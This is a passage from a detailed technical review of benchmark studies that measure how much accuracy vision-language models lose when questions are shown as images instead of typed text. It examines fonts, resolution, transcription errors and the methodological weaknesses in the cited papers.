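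They suspect that the zeros in the last column come from lost spacing. Python uses indentation to decide which lines belong together, as in this example, where `total` starts at 0:

```
for price in [4, 6, 5]:
    total = total + price
print(total)
```

The program adds the three prices and prints 15. If a transcript drops the four spaces before the second line, Python reports an error and runs nothing. If someone repairs it by indenting the last two lines, the program runs but prints 4, 10 and 15. All three versions contain the same letters, digits and symbols, so an error count that ignores spaces would be the same for each.

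Lost indentation alone is a weak explanation for a score of exactly zero, though. In HumanEval the model writes the body of the function, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so correctly for 83 percent of the problems when it saw the image, so it should solve at least a few from a badly spaced description. A fault in how the models marked their answers, or in how the scoring program extracted them, would also produce zeros.

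The code in HumanEval images is also fairly short. In *Seeing Is Coding*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on longer passages. They used their tool CodeOCR to render only the code as an image and kept the instructions and questions as typed text. In the main comparison, each image used as many visual tokens as the code would have used text tokens.

GPT-5.1 had answered 81.5 percent of an existing set of questions about code without seeing the code, presumably from memory. For their question-answering test, Shi and colleagues therefore built 200 new multiple-choice questions from repositories created after August 2025 and, as a control, measured how well each model did without the code. In their completion test, models finished a piece of typed code with help from related code and were scored on how closely the result resembled the original.

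| Model | Questions: no code | Text | Image | Completion: no related code | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.6 | 84.0 | 58.1 | 45.0 | 49.7 | 35.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 37.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 | 39.9 | 49.8 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.3 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 42.6 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.7 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 41.8 | 51.6 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2 | 82.2 | 71.2 | 46.7 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
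| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.9 | 73.4 | 74.8 | 49.7 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.8 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 57.7 |

Five of the seven models lose between 4.5 and 25.9 points on the questions. The two Gemini 3 models gain a little, but they had the lowest scores from text. GPT-5-mini loses points but still has the highest score from images. On code completion, Qwen3-VL-235B does worse with the image than with no related code. When Shi and colleagues shrank its images to an eighth of the tokens, its score rose to 41.1, perhaps because code it could barely read distracted it less.

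Switching from text to images lowers scores less on the other two tasks. When models wrote documentation for a long module, the switch changed their scores by at most 0.8 points. But an AI judge assigned those scores, and it put all seven models between 54.5 and 57.1 when the input was text. A measure that barely separates such different models might also fail to detect a real loss.

In the last task, models judge whether two short functions do the same thing. When the code was shown as an image instead of text, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 64.8 percent and GPT-5.1's from 65.8 to 71.6, while GLM-4.6V's fell from 81.6 to 69.6. Shi and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5-mini's F1 score, which accounts for both missed matches and false alarms, rose by 42 percent. But its scores imply that it missed most of the 100 matching pairs in both formats, recognising about 20 from text and about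 31 from images.

### Logic puzzles in plain text

Some logic puzzles don't depend on how the text is laid out. If Ana sits to the left of Ben and Ben sits to the left of Cleo, the words alone give the order. The BBH problems are also plain text, and Lau and colleagues rendered them as images the same way as MATH-500.

| Model | BBH, text | BBH, image | Loss on BBH | Loss on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
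| InternVL3.5-1B | 38.2 | 31.6 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.3 | 37.7 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5 | 47.1 | 10.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.5 | 77.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 |

The average losses are almost identical, 7.0 points on BBH and 7.2 on MATH-500, but individual models differ. Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses 10.4 points on BBH, about twice its loss on MATH-500, while Qwen3-VL-8B loses less than a third as much on BBH as on MATH-500. Lau and colleagues also tested three models that other groups had made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further, and these lost only 0.9 to 4.6 points on BBH.

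### Puzzles whose layout carries information

In other puzzles, the position of a symbol is part of the problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, introduce CrossMath, a set of 250 arithmetic puzzles in which equations cross like words in a crossword. A very small one might look like this:

```
7  +  ?  =  12
      ×
      4
      =
      ?
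```

The row gives 5 for the first blank, so the column gives 5 × 4 = 20 for the second. A model that reads the symbols in order but ignores the columns gets "12 × 4 = ?" and may answer 48.

The text version of CrossMath is a Markdown table, which separates cells with vertical bars. Qwen3.5-Plus completed 92.8 percent of the puzzles when given the table and 12.4 percent when given the image. When given both, it completed 74.8 percent, 18 points lower than with the table alone.

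The Markdown table marks every cell, but with the image the model has to work out the rows and columns from the positions of the symbols. Xu and colleagues call the versions equivalent, and people checked that each pair contains the same information. However, the loss of 80.4 points partly reflects the difficulty of recovering the layout, so it isn't comparable with the losses on BBH. A picture of the Markdown table would be a closer test of rendered text.

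The scoring also widens the gap, because a puzzle counts as complete only if every blank is right. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of filling each of eight blanks correctly would complete 43 percent of puzzles. Qwen3.5-Plus's accuracy on individual blanks falls from 97.3 to 35.7 percent, a loss of 61.6 points.

Crossword results give some support to the idea that layout is the obstacle. *CrossWordBench* (2025) tested more than 20 models and found that the ones that read the grid more accurately from an image also solved more of the puzzle.

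Layout can favour the image too. In *PixelWorld*, every model answered questions about presentation slides better from images of the slides than from text extracted by OCR, and Gemini 1.5 Flash gained 34 points. Sun and colleagues found a similar gain on questions about scientific papers, where GPT-5.2 scored 51.92 percent from typed text and 77.25 percent from images of the pages. Layout can't explain most of that gain, because the model scored 70.47 percent from plain images of the same text, so the typed version seems to have had some other disadvantage.

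### Do losses grow with the amount of reasoning?

*PixelWorld* proposed in early 2025 that tasks requiring more reasoning lose more accuracy. GPT-4o lost 0.59 points on ARC, fewer than 5 on two collections of language-understanding tasks, and more than 25 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On questions about tables, the losses were also larger for calculations than for checking facts.

The prompts also differed among these tasks, since those for MMLU-Pro asked for step-by-step reasoning and most of the others asked for a direct answer. The images contained artificial noise and were only 256 pixels high, which may have hurt long questions more than short ones. Losses varied widely among tasks that need little calculation. Qwen2-VL-7B gained 2.4 points on yes-or-no questions about a passage and lost 26.9 on a task about what a short passage implies.

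Newer results only partly support the claim. The three 2026 models that Lau and colleagues tested lost three times as many points on GPQA Diamond as on MATH-500, and Qwen3-VL-8B's losses grow from ARC to MMLU to GPQA. But GPQA also requires specialist knowledge, so longer reasoning is only part of what makes it difficult. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, yet Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost 0.15 points on them and 3.07 on ARC. In the REST results, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost 29 points on word problems and 3 on MMLU, while GPT-4o-mini lost more on MMLU than on word problems.

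CrossMath is closer to a direct test because the same pictures contain blanks that need one step and blanks that need four or more. From images, Qwen3.5-27B filled 42.26 percent of the one-step blanks and 5.88 percent of those that needed at least four steps. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence against misperception, which they say would affect short and long chains equally.

That doesn't follow, because a longer chain depends on more symbols and positions, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong. If each step independently had a 42.26 percent chance of success, all four steps would succeed about 3 percent of the time, which is lower than the measured figure. The same arithmetic applies to text shown as an image. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time from text and 95 percent from an image. Its accuracy would be 4 points lower from the image on a one-step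 problem and 26 points lower on an eight-step problem, whether the extra errors come from reading or from reasoning.

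## How much depends on font, size and resolution?

If a model makes extra errors because it misreads the image, larger letters should remove some of them. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU. The model scored 76.0 percent from typed text and 68.5 percent from images in 16-point Arial. Its image score rose to 72.6 percent with 32-point letters and 74.3 percent with 48-point letters. Increasing the letter size alone cut the gap between typed text and images from 7.5 percentage points to 1.7.

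### Pixels and visual tokens per character

A font's point size is a physical height. It becomes a number of pixels once the resolution, in dots per inch (DPI), is fixed:

height in pixels = point size × DPI ÷ 72

Liu and colleagues rendered their text at 72.27 DPI, so one point is almost exactly one pixel. A font's point size includes room for tall letters and for the tails of letters like "g", so an "a" in 16-point Arial is only about 8 pixels tall.

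If the average character is half as wide as the font size, and lines are 1.2 times the font size apart, each character in a 16-pixel font takes up 8 × 19.2 ≈ 154 pixels. A Qwen3-VL token covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, or between six and seven of these characters. The last column applies the same calculation to the 98 characters of the baker's problem, ignoring margins.

| Font size in pixels | Pixels per character | Characters per visual token | Visual tokens for the baker's problem |
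|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 49 | 21 | 5 |
| 16 | 154 | 6.7 | 15 |
| 32 | 614 | 1.7 | 59 |
| 48 | 1,382 | 0.7 | 132 |

Doubling the font size gives each character four times as many pixels and visual tokens.

### Resizing that nobody sees

These figures hold only if the image reaches the encoder at its original size, and the software around a model often resizes it first. An A4 page scanned at 200 DPI measures about 1,654 by 2,339 pixels, and 10-point type on it is 28 pixels tall. If the software shrinks the whole page to Gemma 3's 896 by 896 pixels, the type ends up about 11 pixels tall and looks stretched sideways. The original file stays sharp, so looking at it won't reveal the problem. Some software avoids this by cutting large pages into several crops.

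Software can also enlarge images. With the settings Liu and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-VL enlarges any image with fewer than 1,003,520 pixels. The median VISTA-Bench image is 800 by 187 pixels, so it becomes about 2.6 times as wide and as tall. Type that was 9 pixels high reaches the encoder at about 23 pixels. Enlarging an image can't restore lost detail, but it spreads each character over more visual tokens.

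The enlargement may affect the ranking of models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two MiMo-VL models share this setting, and their gaps, from 0.3 to 2.7 points, are the three smallest among models of about their size. The listed settings for Qwen3-VL-8B, which lost 6.8 points, include no minimum image size. But NEO-9B-SFT has an even higher minimum and lost 31 points, so enlargement alone isn't enough to keep the gap small.

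### Do the studies disagree about fonts?

Sun and colleagues compared a standard font, the same text in inverted colours, a monospaced font and a handwriting font called Priestacy. They report that the choice could change accuracy by up to 47 points. The handwriting font lowered accuracy the most, and the other changes had little effect. Van Sprang and colleagues compared DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a font they list as "Cursive", in an extended version of REST with 1,085 MMLU questions. For 12 of their 15 models, accuracy varied by no more than 2 points across the fonts.

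Sun and colleagues say their result contradicts REST, and suggest this is because they measured accuracy while REST measured consistency. But REST also reports accuracy for each font, so this can't explain the difference.

The figures differ partly because 47 points is the largest change among many model-dataset pairs, while the REST figures describe typical models on MMLU. The 47-point change may also have little to do with misread letters, since moving the instruction out of the image alone cut Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on GSM8K by 90 points.

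REST's main comparison also leaves out questions that the model transcribed wrongly, which hides most of the accuracy lost when a font is hard to read. On correctly transcribed questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 84.3 percent with DejaVu Sans and 83.2 percent with Courier New. On all questions, it scored 82.7 percent with DejaVu Sans and 76.3 percent with Courier New, and most of that 6.4-point gap came from questions it had misread.

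Cursive lowered the same model's score by only half a point across all questions, so the results for handwriting still differ. "Cursive" can mean anything from joined-up script to rounded, separate letters, and the font in REST may be easier to read than Priestacy.

The VISTA-Bench results suggest that a script font does less harm at larger sizes. Liu and colleagues found that Arial, Times New Roman and Cambria gave similar results, while Brush Script was worse. At 16 points, Brush Script lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's MMLU score from 68.5 to 64.5 percent. At 48 points, the model scored 74.0 percent with Brush Script, 74.3 with Arial, and 73.4 with both Times New Roman and Cambria.

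The three studies therefore agree more than they seem to. Switching between ordinary printed fonts barely changes most models' accuracy, but a script font can lower it considerably when the letters are small or hard to tell apart.

### Resolution

Van Sprang and colleagues rendered each question at 50, 100 and 200 DPI and checked that people could still read the text at 50 DPI. In the table, "transcribed" is the share of questions whose letters and digits the model copied without error.

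| Model | Transcribed: 50 DPI | 100 | 200 | Accuracy, all questions: 50 DPI | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.4 | 92.2 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small | 73.9 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.9 | 90.9 | 92.9 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.8 | 95.5 | 96.9 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 | 95.9 | 97.1 | 83.1 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
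| InternVL3-14B | 88.9 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 83.5 |

Lowering the resolution from 200 to 100 DPI changes little, and most of the decline occurs between 100 and 50 DPI. Claude Haiku 4.5's transcription rate falls by 37 points from 200 to 50 DPI, but its accuracy falls by only 10 points, so many of its transcription errors evidently don't affect the answer.

On the questions it transcribes correctly, Haiku scores 82.1 percent at 50 DPI and 83.6 percent at 200 DPI. This small gap isn't enough to show that misreading explains nearly all of the loss, because the two scores come from different sets of questions. The ones a model can still transcribe at 50 DPI are probably shorter and easier. This can shift the scores noticeably. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scores higher on correctly transcribed questions at 50 DPI than at 200 DPI, 76.1 percent against 71.4, while its accuracy on all questions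 barely changes.

InternVL3-14B doesn't have this problem because it transcribes about 89 percent of questions at every resolution. Its answer accuracy still rises by 3.3 points from 50 to 200 DPI, which suggests that answering can require a clearer image than copying does. The number of visual tokens can't explain the rise, because the model uses about 1,600 at each resolution.

In REST, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was almost as accurate with 50 DPI images as with text, and the images used about a quarter fewer tokens (about 106 visual tokens per question instead of 142 text tokens). On all questions, it scored 79.7 percent from images and 80.0 percent from text. REST also reports an image score 1.8 points higher than the text score, but that image score covers only the questions the model transcribed correctly, while the text score matches the one for the full set.

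Sun and colleagues found a similar threshold on ARC. Most models stayed accurate when the images shrank to half their original width and height, but their accuracy fell sharply at smaller sizes. InternVL3.5-8B was equally accurate at every size they tried.

Very large letters can also lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B, one of the largest open models, on MMLU. It scored 90.1 percent from typed text, between 90.1 and 91.1 percent from images with text at 9 to 48 points, and 88.2 percent at 64 points. The researchers attribute such declines to line wrapping, since very large letters leave room for only a few words per line.

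### The shape of the image

Lau and colleagues rendered MATH-500 a second time with every problem in a square image.

| Model | Text | Ordinary image | Square image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 37.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 39.9 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 58.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 70.9 | 68.6 |

The change of shape increased the average loss by half, from 7.2 points to 10.8. Lau and colleagues conclude that the gap doesn't depend on one particular way of rendering, which is true of its direction but not its size. Some of the increase probably comes from reading errors, because transcription accuracy also fell for all four models, by 1.2 to 5.6 points.

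Changing the width and margins of VISTA-Bench images had smaller and less consistent effects. Narrowing the images from 800 to 512 pixels lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 1.8 points and raised InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.9.

### Colour

Most models in REST scored higher with red or yellow text than with black. Red text gave higher scores for 13 of the 15 models, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which scored 86.8 percent with red and 81.9 percent with black. All 15 did better with at least one of the six colours.

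This is weak evidence that colour helps. Van Sprang and colleagues gave each question only one colour, so each colour covers about 181 of the 1,085 questions. For a model that gets 84 percent right, the standard error on 181 questions is 2.7 points. With six colours, a model will usually beat its black-text score on at least one by chance.

The agreement among models doesn't prove that red text helps either, because all of them were tested on the same questions in red. If those questions happened to be easier, every model would seem to benefit from red text. Comparing red and black on the same 181 questions would be a fairer test.

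### Do extra visual tokens do harm by themselves?

White space seems to do little harm to accuracy, at least when the question is given as text. In the blank-image test by Hua and colleagues, accuracy barely changed for any of the nine models, even when many blank images preceded the question.

Replacing phrases in the questions with images of the same words, about 4.6 per question on average, lowered the accuracy of seven of the nine models by between 0.4 and 7.0 points, with GPT-5.1 losing the least and InternVL3-78B the most. The other two fell much further, InternVL3-1B from 50.2 to 29.7 percent and LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 71.0 to 31.5 percent, not far above guessing. Blank images did not lower these two models' accuracy, so their difficulty was in using the words in the images.

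### Real document pages

Rendered text may look unlike anything a model saw in training, whereas scanned papers and web pages are familiar. Sun and colleagues argue that this explains part of the accuracy gap between text and images, because models often lose little on real pages and sometimes gain. They base this on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, and SQuAD, a set about Wikipedia passages.

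On QASPER, plain renderings of the text produce most of the gain that page images do. On the full question set, this varies by model.

| Model | Typed text | Rendered text | Real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.4 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48.1 | 63.0 | 55.3 |

For GPT-5, the look of a real page adds less than 1 point, and InternVL3-8B does worse with real pages than with plain renderings, so a familiar appearance explains little of the gain.

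The typed-text scores may be so low partly because of the scoring. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was correct, but Sun and colleagues also computed F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. GPT-5's F1 scores were 29.2 from typed text, 29.8 from rendered text and 28.3 from real pages. The 20-point gain disappears under F1, so it might reflect the form of the answers more than their content, though F1 is a crude measure for free-form answers.

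The inputs may also have contained different information, because the page images show figures that the typed text leaves out. Sun and colleagues write that they removed questions that depend on figures or tables, but the QASPER scores in their main results match the appendix rows labeled as figure- and table-dependent. On these questions, GPT-5 scored 6.8 points higher with real pages than with rendered text, compared with 0.8 points higher on the full set, as one would expect if the figures helped.

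On SQuAD, five of the six models score lower from screenshots than from typed passages, which gives little support to the idea that real pages are easy. Qwen3-VL-8B falls from 95.0 to 85.5 percent and InternVL3.5-8B from 98.0 to 86.0. The exception is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rises from 80.0 to 83.5. GPT-5.2 has the largest reported loss, from 97.5 to 71.69, but the second figure is probably a mistake. The judge gave each of the 100 answers 0, half a point or 1, so the average can't be 71.69, and the appendix lists the same number as the F1 score.

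The SQuAD passages and screenshots don't always match either. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the screenshot shows a different version of the Wikipedia article, with several sentences reworded. SQuAD includes questions whose answers aren't in the passage, and a revised article could contain some of those answers. With only 100 questions, a few such cases would change the result noticeably.

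### What a study needs to report

Readers can interpret a text-image gap only if they know what reached the encoder. A study should therefore state:

- the typeface, and the height of the characters in pixels after any resizing
- the width and height of the images, the model's minimum and maximum size, and the resulting number of visual tokens
- whether the typed and pictured versions contain exactly the same words, and whether the picture adds anything else
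- whether the scores include questions that the model misread.

The height of text in pixels depends on point size as well as DPI. At 50 DPI, 12-point type is about 8 pixels tall and 24-point type about 17. Van Sprang and colleagues give the DPI but not the point size.

Repeating the test with letters two or three times as large is an easy additional check. If Liu and colleagues had stopped at 16 points, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on MMLU would have looked more than four times as large as it was at 48 points.

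## Do misread characters account for the wrong answers?

Larger letters brought Qwen3-VL-8B's image score on MMLU almost up to its text score, so misreading probably causes some of the loss when letters are small. But models also lose accuracy on clear images whose words they can transcribe perfectly. Researchers test how much misreading contributes by asking a model to transcribe an image in one run and answer the question in another, then comparing the results.

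A correct transcript shows that the image is legible and that the model can recover the characters from the visual tokens. In the open models that most of these studies test, the encoder produces the same visual tokens whatever the instruction, so the characters should be recoverable in the answering run too. But the language model can still misread an 18 as a 13 while working on the problem, so a correct transcript doesn't prove that the model read the text correctly when it produced the answer.

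### Leaving out the misread questions

REST's main scores leave out questions that the models misread, but adding them back changes little. Claude Haiku 4.5's consistency falls from 90.3 to 90.1 percent, and Gemma 3 4B's falls the most, from 53.9 to 52.3 percent.

Haiku transcribed 98.2 percent of the questions correctly, so the misread ones could lower its consistency by less than 2 points even if it had been inconsistent on all of them. Comparing its consistency on all questions with its consistency on the correctly transcribed ones shows that inconsistency persists without transcription errors, but there are too few misread questions to show that misreading is harmless. On REST's harder images, many of them at low resolution, Haiku's consistency is 45.8 percent on all questions and 65.7 percent on the ones it transcribed correctly.

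The accuracy scores allow a better test, because some of the weaker models misread many MMLU questions. Gemma 3 4B transcribed 73.4 percent of them correctly. Its accuracy from typed text was 68.0 percent on those questions and 64.0 percent on all questions, which gives its text accuracy on the rest:

(64.0 − 0.734 × 68.0) ÷ 0.266 ≈ 53

The same calculation for the image scores, and for three other models, gives these results:

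| Model | Share misread | Text → image, transcribed correctly | Text → image, misread | Gap, transcribed correctly | Gap, misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27% | 68 → 57 | 53 → 43 | 11 | 10 |
| Phi-3.5 | 21% | 61 → 33 | 47 → 27 | 29 | 20 |
| Phi-4 | 15% | 47 → 31 | 34 → 26 | 16 | 8 |
| InternVL3-2B | 11% | 62 → 57 | 58 → 51 | 5 | 7 |

The gap between Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on typed questions and on images of them is about the same whether or not it transcribed the question correctly. It scores 14 points lower on the questions it misread than on those it transcribed correctly when both are shown as images, and 15 points lower when both are typed, so the misread questions are simply harder.

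The Phi models' results are less informative, because their image scores on misread questions are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing and could not fall much lower. InternVL3-2B's gap is slightly larger on misread questions, but rounding in the published scores could account for most of the difference.

These results make sense if most transcription errors are trivial. A REST question can have up to 800 characters, and one wrong letter is enough to count it as misread.

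### Puzzles with few symbols

The algebra puzzles in REST, which van Sprang and colleagues call SOEBENCH, keep the reading as simple as possible. Each puzzle has three, four or five unknowns with values from 1 to 9, as many clue equations as unknowns, and a final expression to work out. The equations contain only digits, the letters A to E and basic operators. A model can't guess a coefficient from context, so a correct transcript means that it read the digits from the image.

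Eleven of the 15 models transcribed all 150 puzzles correctly, and two others missed one each. The results below cover the puzzles that each model transcribed correctly.

| Model | Text | Image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.2 | 57.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 87.2 | 75.2 | −12.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.0 | 76.0 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.7 | 97.3 | −1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.7 | 97.3 | +0.6 |
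| Phi-4 | 13.3 | 17.3 | +4.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 14.0 | 33.3 | +19.3 |

These puzzles are weak evidence for Van Sprang and colleagues' conclusion that models inherently do better with text. If we leave out DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, which transcribed no puzzle correctly, eight models do better with text and six with images, and the average loss from using images is only 1 point.

The puzzles give more convincing evidence about particular models. Of the 149 puzzles that Qwen2.5-VL-32B transcribed correctly, it solves 18 fewer from images than from text. Even if the format had changed its result on 60 puzzles, that loss would be more than twice its standard error. InternVL3-2B solves 29 more from images, and misreading can't explain a gain. Something besides legibility must be able to raise or lower scores by more than 10 points. The wording of the prompts and the way the model sets out its working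 are both possible causes.

### What the 92 percent figure leaves open

Lau and colleagues compared transcripts with answers for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Qwen3-VL-8B's results on the images were:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 351 | 133 |
| Incorrect transcript | 5 | 11 |

Of the 144 wrong answers, 133 (92 percent) came with a correct transcript. Lau and colleagues take this as evidence that the model mainly has trouble reasoning from the image, not perceiving it.

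But most of these errors would occur without the image, because the model scores 75.53 percent from typed text and so would get about 122 problems wrong anyway. A model could transcribe all 122 of those problems correctly, still get them wrong from images, and get 11 more wrong because it misreads them. Misreading would then account for the whole drop in accuracy, even though 92 percent of the 133 wrong answers have correct transcripts.

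Errors rose by about 22, from 122 to 144. Eleven of the wrong answers had a bad transcript. If misreading caused all 11, it would account for half of the increase.

That is probably too high, because the model would have missed some of those problems anyway. It got 27 percent of the correctly transcribed problems wrong. At that rate, it would have missed 4 or 5 of the 16 badly transcribed problems even if it had read them correctly. That leaves 6 or 7 extra errors, or about 30 percent of the increase.

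The same estimate for the other three models in the study gives a wide range.

| Model | Wrong from image | Share with correct transcript | Increase over text | Wrong with bad transcript | Estimate due to misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 310 | 86% | 35 | 43 of 50 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 300 | 92% | 54 | 25 of 34 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 209 | 96% | 28 | 9 of 12 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 144 | 92% | 22 | 11 of 16 | 7 |

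Across the models, misreading accounts for about 29 of 139 additional errors, or roughly a fifth. The share ranges from 9 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 38 percent for InternVL3.5-1B. For both Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-8B, 92 percent of wrong answers have correct transcripts, but the estimated share of additional errors due to misreading differs by a factor of three.

I think a fifth is a rough figure, more likely too high than too low, at least for errors that show up in a transcript. The estimate assumes that badly transcribed problems are otherwise no harder than the rest. Gemma 3 4B's results on MMLU suggest that they are harder, and in that case the difference in difficulty accounted for the entire effect. To correct for this, Lau and colleagues could report how often each model solves the badly transcribed problems from typed text.

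The increase of 22 wrong answers is also a net figure. If using images turned 40 right answers wrong and 18 wrong answers right, then even if all 11 wrong answers with bad transcripts were among those 40, they would make up only about a quarter of them.

### Reading in the run that answers

These estimates all leave out problems that a model transcribed correctly in one run and misread in the other. When a model writes out its working, researchers can check it for such misreadings. Lau and colleagues print several wrong answers from images next to right answers from text, and the wrong answers fail in quite different ways.

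Qwen3-VL-8B read one problem correctly from an image and then made a counting mistake. It had to count the pairs of integers (a, b) for which |a + bi| ≤ 5. It copied the condition correctly and rewrote it as a² + b² ≤ 25, but when a is 2 it allowed b to run only from −3 to 3, although 2² + 4² is 20. It counted 63 pairs instead of 81.

In another problem, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to find what power of 4 equals 8. It read the problem correctly from the image and found the right exponent, 3/2, but gave 4^(3/2) as its final answer, which counts as wrong.

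A third example is harder to classify. Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3, and the problem asks what number he should multiply 10 by. The correct answer is 3/2, but from the image Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 15, the result of the division. It may have skipped the problem's last sentence, or read it and then lost track of it. A perfect transcript from a separate run can't show which happened.

Lau and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures after correct reading, so the cases can't show how common each kind of failure is. Someone could check whether each answer restates the numbers correctly, but only if the model writes out enough of its work.

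The same study includes a test that doesn't rely on transcripts. The researchers gave each model the typed problem together with its image, so it had the correct characters even if it misread the image. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 58.8 percent with text alone, 55.3 percent with both text and image, and 51.6 percent with the image alone. Adding the typed text therefore recovered only about half of the accuracy lost with the image alone.

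This is fairly good evidence that misreading isn't the whole explanation, but the wording of the prompt weakens it. The prompt introduces the typed problem as a description of the image, an odd way to pose a mathematics problem that may itself have lowered scores. A model could also have relied on the image despite having the text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B accounts for most of the remaining loss. It was still 7.6 points below its text score, while the other three were 1.9 to 2.5 points below theirs.

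### Why error rates predict accuracy poorly

Sun and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.24 between word error rate and accuracy on images across all their models and tasks, assuming the paper's "0.238" is missing a minus sign. Differences in word error rate therefore account for only about 6 percent of the variation in accuracy. They conclude that overall transcription quality is a poor predictor of accuracy, and suggest that errors in a few critical places, such as operators or variable names, may matter more than the average error rate.

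In the baker's problem, for example, perhaps five of the 20 words are essential to the answer. Suppose three models each transcribe 100 problems like it and get exactly one word wrong per problem.

| Where the errors fall | Word error rate | Problems damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Only in unimportant words | 5% | 0 |
| Anywhere, at random | 5% | about 25 |
| Only in essential words | 5% | 100 |

A count of problems in which every number, operator and negation survived would tell these models apart.

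The correlation would probably be weak even with a better measure of errors, because it uses accuracy on images rather than the drop in accuracy from text to images. Much of the variation in image accuracy comes from task difficulty, model ability and problems with answer formats.

Pooling different tasks can even hide a real effect of misreading. Suppose two models transcribe an easy set of long questions with word error rates of 2 and 4 percent, and score 92 and 88 percent. On a hard set of short questions, their error rates are 0.5 and 1 percent, and they score 42 and 38 percent. The model with more errors scores lower on both sets, but the correlation between error rate and score across all four results is +0.80, because the easy questions are longer and produce more errors. A fairer analysis would compare error rates with losses in accuracy within each task.

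Liu and colleagues propose that models which are better at recognising text have smaller gaps. They point out that Qwen3-VL-8B beats InternVL3.5-8B on two reading benchmarks (96.1 to 92.3 on DocVQA and 896 to 832 on OCRBench) and loses less accuracy on rendered questions. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and other results for this pair show the opposite. On the GSM8K images that Sun and colleagues used, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points and InternVL3.5-8B lost nothing.

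### Transcripts from other OCR systems

Liu and colleagues also had separate OCR systems transcribe the VISTA-Bench questions and gave the transcripts to the models as typed text. They used the older program Tesseract and two newer models built for reading documents, DeepSeek-OCR and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5.

| How the model received the question | Qwen3-VL-8B, all items | Qwen3-VL-8B, text-only items | InternVL3.5-8B, all items | InternVL3.5-8B, text-only items |
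|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 59.1 | 68.4 | 59.3 | 71.2 |
| PaddleOCR-VL transcript | 56.0 | 65.8 | 56.9 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR transcript | 55.3 | 65.4 | 55.3 | 66.6 |
| Image | 52.3 | 58.2 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| Tesseract transcript | 33.2 | 37.6 | 35.4 | 42.8 |

With transcripts from PaddleOCR-VL, the accuracy loss relative to the original text shrinks from 6.8 points to 3.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 9.1 to 2.4 for InternVL3.5-8B. Liu and colleagues see this as support for their view that perception is the main bottleneck. They argue that a strong OCR system should have restored nearly all of the lost accuracy if recognition were the only problem, so the remaining loss reflects a deeper difference between typed text and text in pixels.

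The remaining loss can't be evidence of that, because it is the difference in accuracy between two typed versions of the question. If PaddleOCR-VL transcribes a question exactly, the model receives the same input as in the text condition, and its accuracy can differ only by chance. Any systematic loss must come from questions where the transcript differs from the original. VISTA-Bench includes formulas, code, small type and a brush script, which give an OCR system many chances to make mistakes. The losses of 3.1 and 2.4 points are best explained by PaddleOCR-VL's own errors and changes of format.

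The transcripts recover 3.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 6.7 for InternVL3.5-8B, but these gains are harder to interpret. A transcript corrects characters that the model would have misread, but it also replaces the image of the question with typed text. A model that read every character correctly but reasoned less well from images would also improve. Separating these explanations would require knowing which questions each model misread.

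Tesseract's results give the clearest evidence that misreading can lower accuracy. Both models score more than 21 points lower with Tesseract's transcripts than with PaddleOCR-VL's, and the difference comes from the transcripts alone, since the models received typed text in both cases. The models also score 15 to 19 points higher when working directly from the images than from Tesseract's transcripts, so they evidently read these images much better than Tesseract does.

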